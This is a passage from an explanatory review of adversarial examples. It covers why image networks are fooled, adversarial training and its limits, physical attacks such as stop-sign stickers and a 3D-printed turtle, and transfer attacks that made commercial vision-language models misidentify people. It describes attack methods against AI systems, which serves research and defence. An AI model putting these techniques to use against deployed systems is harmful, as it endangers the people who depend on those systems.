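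Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile features. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, which suggests that overfitting was the cause.

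In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that this kind of learning doesn't require adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had mislabelled, and it did better than chance on the original test set. A network's mistakes reflect the rules it uses, so a second network can learn some of those rules from them.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that bugs can cause adversarial examples too. They had claimed only that fixing bugs would not be enough while networks also use fragile features. They saw Wallace's result as another example of the same process. If a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, a second network trained on that label may learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations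 did not transfer to other networks and that a new network could not learn useful features from them, as their account of transfer would predict.

It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small, visible parts of an object, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

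### Too many features in too little space

The work on fragile features does not explain how a network stores them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the way networks store features makes them vulnerable. In many networks, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can store far more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

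Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. When the network reads feature $j$ from the layer's output $h$, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly, each with the sign that pushes $v_j\cdot h$ the same way. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can shift $v_j\cdot h$ by $\sqrt{5}\,\epsilon$, or about $2.24\,\epsilon$, compared with at most $\epsilon$ if the features didn't overlap. The perturbation would look like noise because the features it activates have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

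Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and attacks then caused larger reconstruction errors. The one exception was a temporary dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

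Making features rarer also changes the data, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same data. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier. Gorton and Lewis could not change its superposition, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but might have another cause. In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many of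 these features as clean images, whereas FGSM images activated only 2% more.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) controlled the overlap in small networks by limiting the number of units. The networks had to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum. When there were fewer units than groups, the perturbations PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlap, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When there was a unit for every group, 1,000 attempts at each budget found no adversarial examples.

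The same networks may explain why attacks made for one network can transfer to another. Features that often occur together end up in directions that interfere less, so correlations between features affect how a network arranges them. When Stevinson and colleagues used independent features, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When they correlated the features so strongly that every network learned nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

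Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had only two units for ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about a network with room for every class. The two-unit network also had a clean accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

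In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) offers a link to the work on fragile features. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, so they had fewer features to store. The setup made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the formula for the attack budget gives a perturbation roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take. The four levels also came from the range where adversarial training has this effect.

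### How much of image space counts as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues looked at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", including those that look nothing like a cat. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th main direction, the effective number of dimensions is

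$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This estimate of dimension is 4 for four equal variances, but only about 1.2 for variances of 9 and 1. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had equally large manifolds for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

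If a class fills nearly all of image space, every picture should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this distance for a random $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. That is still a Euclidean distance of about 7, while the usual max-norm limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. The model gives the right trend but doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small.

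Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds that were further from random noise. The most robust had manifolds averaging about 250 dimensions. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest-dimensional manifolds produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise. This fits how perturbations change after adversarial training.

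But the correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training could lower it while making the network robust in some other way. The sampling method also links the two measurements. The samples start as noise, which varies in every dimension, so they will still look high-dimensional if a small change is enough to make the network confident.

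Reducing the dimension of the region each class occupies may make a network more robust, but a network can gain considerable robustness before the dimension of every class falls. A linear classifier assigns each class half of the space, which has full dimension, yet an image can be far from the boundary. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy although its frog class still occupied about 3,016 dimensions.

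### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Fragile features are clues in the data, and superposition is one way a network might store them. Near-linearity along the gradient would explain why the resulting weaknesses are so easy to find. Large perceptual manifolds are consistent with all of these accounts, because anything that puts errors close to every image will also spread each class widely through image space.

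Researchers still disagree about the role of fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone don't explain why robust networks shrink the whole region assigned to a class.

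The causal evidence is strongest for the explanation based on training data, because Ilyas and colleagues made full-sized networks more robust by changing only that data. A comparable test for superposition would be to reduce it directly in an ordinary image classifier and see whether robust accuracy rises. For perceptual manifolds, the test would be to train a network to lower their dimension without showing it any adversarial examples.

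## Can training remove adversarial examples?

The obvious remedy is to train a network on adversarial examples labelled with the correct answers. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their search was too slow to supply fresh examples throughout training. FGSM made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after one FGSM step:

$$\tilde L(x,y;\theta) = \alpha\,L(x,y;\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)),\,y;\theta\big).$$

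They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and computed new examples at every step, because the perturbations that fool a network change as it learns.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly with ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%, but with adversarial training its error averaged 0.78% over five runs. The adversarially trained larger network had an error of 17.9% on FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without adversarial training. Its confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%.

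Logistic regression shows what this kind of training rewards. The worst perturbation lowers $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training on it alone means minimising

$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|}\Big).$$

Large weights now raise the loss, much as they do under weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. But the penalty here fades once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty doesn't depend on how well the model is doing.

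### Label leaking

The 17.9% figure came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed how misleading such a test can be in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 photographs, half of them replaced by adversarial versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack made the images easier to classify: the network classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly and 88.7% of photographs altered by up to 8/255.

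They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces a pattern so regular that the network can learn to recognise the label from it. The effect disappeared when they stepped toward the least likely class instead, which doesn't require the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, because its networks showed the effect even without true labels. It suggests that one-step training bends the loss so that a step along the gradient lowers it.

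Avoiding label leaking did not make the networks robust. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 for a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made by stepping toward the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step toward the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
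| Many steps toward any wrong class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

They also tried training on examples from the many-step attacks, but gained nothing from it and suspected that they needed much larger networks.

### Training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues got many-step training to work a year later. They started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\Big].$$

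The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss is close to zero on every image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they used PGD to approximate it. On CIFAR-10, one training iteration goes like this:

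1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the correct labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed, and update the weights.

One random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

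Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed in step 5, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with a single weight $\theta$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, which gives a loss of $\theta^2/2$, and the slope of this worst loss is $\theta$. Holding $\delta$ fixed at its worst value and differentiating the original loss with respect to $\theta$ gives the same slope. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. A ReLU network under PGD has neither, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

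The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each iteration computes seven gradients for the images and one for the weights, while ordinary training computes only the one for the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, and a full run took almost 83 hours. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration of the ten-step version now in common use takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

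Robust networks also have to be larger, because a decision boundary that avoids a whole box around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that a small MNIST network was accurate after ordinary training but gave the same answer for every digit when trained against PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD requires a lot of computation, which renewed interest in one-step training. Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work if each FGSM step started from a random point within the perturbation limit. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points.

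| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

One-step training took about 12 minutes, and PGD training took 69 minutes. An exact verifier confirmed the robustness on small MNIST networks, where such a check was possible. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of digits after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

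The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses, while the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that a random start does not reliably prevent this in longer runs. It proposed checking for a collapse every 20 batches and, after one, switching to PGD training until the network recovers.

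Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and ten-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0, so the one-step attack used in training no longer pointed toward the errors that PGD could find, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

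To see why training doesn't undo the collapse, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along this line, but the network lost 69 to 77% of its robust accuracy, so the loss did almost nothing to push the weights back.

Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. It fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan added loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images similar. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

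### From 44% to 74%

The best scores come from many-step training. These are the leading CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 in different years, from the April 2026 RobustBench ranking. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
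| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | More photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Better loss functions helped early on, but most of the later progress came from more data and larger networks. WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% in 2020 with no added images, 64.20% in 2021 with one million synthetic images, and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better image generator. Training methods also changed over those years, so not all of the gain came from the added images. A single 2021 paper compared network sizes more cleanly by training every network with a million synthetic images. A small ResNet-18 scored 56.66%, WideResNet-28-10 60.73%, WideResNet-70-16 64.20%, and the deeper WideResNet-106-16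 64.58%.

Extra images matter so much partly because of robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that when PGD training goes on too long, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its resistance to stronger attacks even on the training images. Stopping early gave 53.42% robust accuracy on test images, about as good as the more elaborate methods of the time. A generator that keeps supplying new images makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data.

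The 2024 record seems to have lasted. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), a June paper that proposes an add-on for robust networks, still listed it first.

### A predicted ceiling

The record network came out of an attempt by Bartoldson and colleagues to find out how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For $N$ weights and $D$ images of perfect quality, it is

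$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get.

The formula implied that the previous leader, with 267 million weights, was too big for the number of images it had trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with the previous leader's 70.69%. Reaching 73.71% took more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

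It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, estimated at about the same level, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. The practical conclusion that scaling this method up won't solve the problem would hold even if the figure were far off.

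One reason for a ceiling below 100% is that people also misclassify some of the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They got about 64% right on average. If people would get the other 7,371 images right, human accuracy on the whole altered test set is 90.46%.

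They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence, or if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) got it right. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed what the picture showed. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

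So at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an allowed change can alter the correct label of some images, which means a perfect score isn't a sensible target. The close match between the 90% ceiling and the human figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because three researchers judged images built to fool one particular network, and a better network would face different images. Invalid images also account for only a minority of the failures, since 1,902 of the 2,629 were still valid.

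### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but it usually lowers clean accuracy on harder datasets. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training lowered it by less than one percentage point but gave little real robustness. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

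Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of this loss may be unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features together indicate it almost perfectly. An attacker can't change the strong feature much, but can shift all the weak ones so that together they match the other class. The attacked input then looks the same as an unaltered member of the other class whose strong feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify most of those unaltered inputs correctly, so it misclassifies most of the attacked ones, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

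Whether photographs are like this is an empirical question, and the ranking suggests that much of the observed loss came instead from training on too few images, which lowered both robust and clean accuracy. Between 2020 and 2023, WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points, and its clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 93.25%.

The size of the remaining gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The record network's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below RobustBench's ordinary reference network, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones.

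| Dataset and max-norm budget | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Average gap between the ten most robust networks and the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

Bunzel could not find an ordinary version of the same design for about half of the 186 networks and used a related one instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap in the middle column shrinks to 14.0 points.

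Robust accuracy on ImageNet has roughly doubled since 2020, when Wong and colleagues reached 30.18% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 with 12 hours of one-step training. The best figure in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%. The 4/255 budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Because adversarial training takes so much computation, researchers have looked for robustness that arises without it. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained in the ordinary way became robust if training continued long after they had fitted their data. They likened this to grokking, in which a network's test accuracy suddenly improves long after it has memorised the training set.

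van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect and traced it mostly to faulty arithmetic. With the cross-entropy loss, long training keeps pushing the logits apart until rounding spoils the gradients that PGD needs, the same problem that the DLR loss was designed to avoid. When van den Beemt and colleagues scaled the logits down before attacking a CIFAR-10 network, almost none of its robustness was left. With a squared-error loss the cause was the optimiser, which magnified tiny gradients into destructively large steps, and capping the magnification removed the effect. Some of their small MNIST networks did keep a little robustness under the stronger attacks.

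*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes a stronger candidate, which changes the network's design so that its units behave like coupled oscillators, each pulled toward agreement with its neighbours. The network first learns, without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then trains normally on labelled images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under attack is 76.63%, compared with 73.71% in the RobustBench ranking. The two figures come from different tests because the oscillators start in random states and RobustBench excludes random networks. This network was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws.

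Most of the robustness seems to come from the oscillators. Without the predictive stage, the network still scored 64.98%, whereas an ordinary ResNet with that stage scored close to zero. But the result depends on a narrow choice of settings. Changing each oscillator from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. The network passed several checks for gradient masking, including Square Attack and transferred examples. As with earlier randomised defences, an attack designed specifically for the network will be a harder test.

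## Do adversarial examples persist in the physical world and in newer models?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker gives the network an image file and controls every pixel. A robot or a car gets its images from a camera, and blur, noise and changes in lighting might erase a perturbation that changes pixel values by only a few steps out of 255.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples persist in the physical world in 2016, using the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone in normal indoor light, and automatically cropped the pictures out of the photos. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive being photographed. For each experiment, they picked 102 images at random.

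They also calculated a destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly once they had been printed and photographed. An adversarial image was successful if the network classified the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. The table shows the results for a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photos | Destruction rate |
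|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps toward any wrong class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photos of the clean images was 71 to 80%. The attack that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective after printing, probably because iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photographing blur. A second experiment supports this explanation. It used only images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence, which should be the hardest errors to undo. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step attack but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterative attacks.

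Small perturbations often failed to survive. At 2/255, the camera undid 61.1% of even the one-step examples.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, mainly because the attacks did not account for the printer. When the attacks instead computed their loss from the network's outputs on photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

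### Do distance and angle destroy the effect?

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed their printed images head-on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera views a road sign from many distances and angles. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which must locate objects in a scene as well as label them. They altered photographs of stop signs by up to 51/255, printed them, and photographed the prints from two distances.

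| Printed stop sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, the search used by Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved detection at close range and had no visible effect from further away. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so an attack had few detections left to disrupt. By contrast, FGSM perturbations computed on a traffic-sign classifier did more harm at the longer distance, where recognition fell from 30% to 7%, than at the shorter one, where it fell from 67% to 47%.

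Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. A car could therefore take a majority vote over many video frames as it approaches a sign. When they drove toward printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, the detector rarely misread the altered ones. In one case it mistook a sign for a sports ball, but only in two frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

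### A turtle that looks like a rifle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such patterns. They invented expectation over transformation, the averaging method that later broke randomised defences, for this purpose. The attack does not optimise one picture. It looks for an altered version $x'$ of the original $x$ that works on average over many simulated views $t$:

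$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $y'$. The second penalises visible colour differences, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each view has its own distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise. For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on its surface. For a fixed pose, every pixel in the view is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attack can compute gradients through the rendering.

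In simulation, flat images made this way produced the chosen wrong answer in 96.4% of random views, and 200 virtual objects did so in 83.4%. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photos, as another wrong class in 16, and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong class in 31, and correctly in 10. It always recognised prints without the perturbation.

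Changing the viewpoint therefore defeats an attack unless the attacker designed it to work across viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues also found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. The physical evidence is limited to two objects and one classifier, and the attackers had access to the classifier's weights.

### Stop signs and commercial cars

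Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign to fool a classifier. They optimised the stickers using both photographs of real signs in different conditions and simulated changes. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

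In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the classifier was easier to fool because it received only a 32-by-32-pixel picture cropped to the sign, and the cropping removed most of the variation in size and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, which it does imprecisely, and it can also use the surroundings.

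Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical patterns that could fool a detector in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Two months earlier, they were among the researchers who saw no evidence that any such pattern could exist. They optimised three stop-sign patterns over frames from 12 videos, and all three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when added digitally to new videos. When printed as signs, two worked only occasionally. The third worked better, and its pattern was by far the most extreme.

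These signs fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. They test whether a network can ignore conspicuous marks that a driver would ignore. Success with them does not measure robust accuracy at a perturbation budget such as 8/255, because stickers and bold patterns change some pixels far more than that budget allows.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition, but a broader test found that such success is rare. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands. They computed sticker patterns using two public detectors, put them on stop signs and speed-limit signs, and drove toward each sign three times. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and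 sign, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are $n$ independent moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, it succeeds overall with probability

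$$p^n .$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, this is only 12%. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to work only once, so its chance of success is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 88% even with $p = 0.1$.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that was fooled twice had it. All the patterns were also transferred from other models, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the cars' own networks are robust.

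An error by one component may not affect a self-driving car's behaviour. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a component miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting the driving system as a whole. But it also cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

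### Did new designs or larger models remove the problem?

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, but the single FGSM step described earlier fooled one vision transformer on most CIFAR-10 images. Many of the largest current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. A vision encoder, often CLIP or a similar network, turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. The language model uses these to produce its answer, so a perturbation that changes the embeddings can change the answer.

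Changes to a physical scene can also fool CLIP-type models. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) showed that triangular patterns of light on everyday objects caused CLIP-type models to misclassify the objects and larger models to write wrong captions.

Adversarial examples made on a small, old-fashioned network can also fool a much larger model. In *Are LMMs Robust to Small Image Perturbations?*, Prach (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, which has over four billion weights, on sorting CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes. It got 86.9% right. Many adversarial examples computed on a small convolutional network fooled it, but this took larger perturbations than fooling the small network did. The small network's accuracy was already below chance at a Euclidean distance of 0.3, while the published examples that fooled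 Phi-4 go up to 2, which is more than a max-norm limit of 8/255 allows. Some of these perturbations changed what the picture showed, so not every wrong answer was a model error.

There is little evidence on whether a model's size alone affects its resistance to adversarial examples. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) attacked two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL by altering both pictures and their captions, then asking the model whether each picture matched its caption. One attack succeeded 64.70% of the time on the version with three billion weights and 66.60% on the version with seven billion. Small GPT-5 models resisted better than small GPT-4.1 models, but the two families differ in more than size.

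### Testing six commercial models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of commercial models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, covering GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They had no access to these models' weights, so they ran standard PGD on several public CLIP models, usually with a budget of 8/255, to make a picture's embedding resemble that of a different picture or a phrase. They chose a well-known method to find out how much an attacker could do without inventing a new one.

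The main identity test used photographs of ten public figures. Each person's photograph was altered in nine versions, each meant to make a model mistake that person for one of the other nine. The models had to name the person shown in each of the 90 images.

| Model | Named the person the attack aimed for | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
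| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The last column includes answers that named nobody, so it overstates how often a model gave a false name. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing because they refuse to identify people in photographs, but altered images can still fool them. When the team altered a screenshot of a news article about an actor's death, both models named a different celebrity in every attempt, although the article gave the actor's name.

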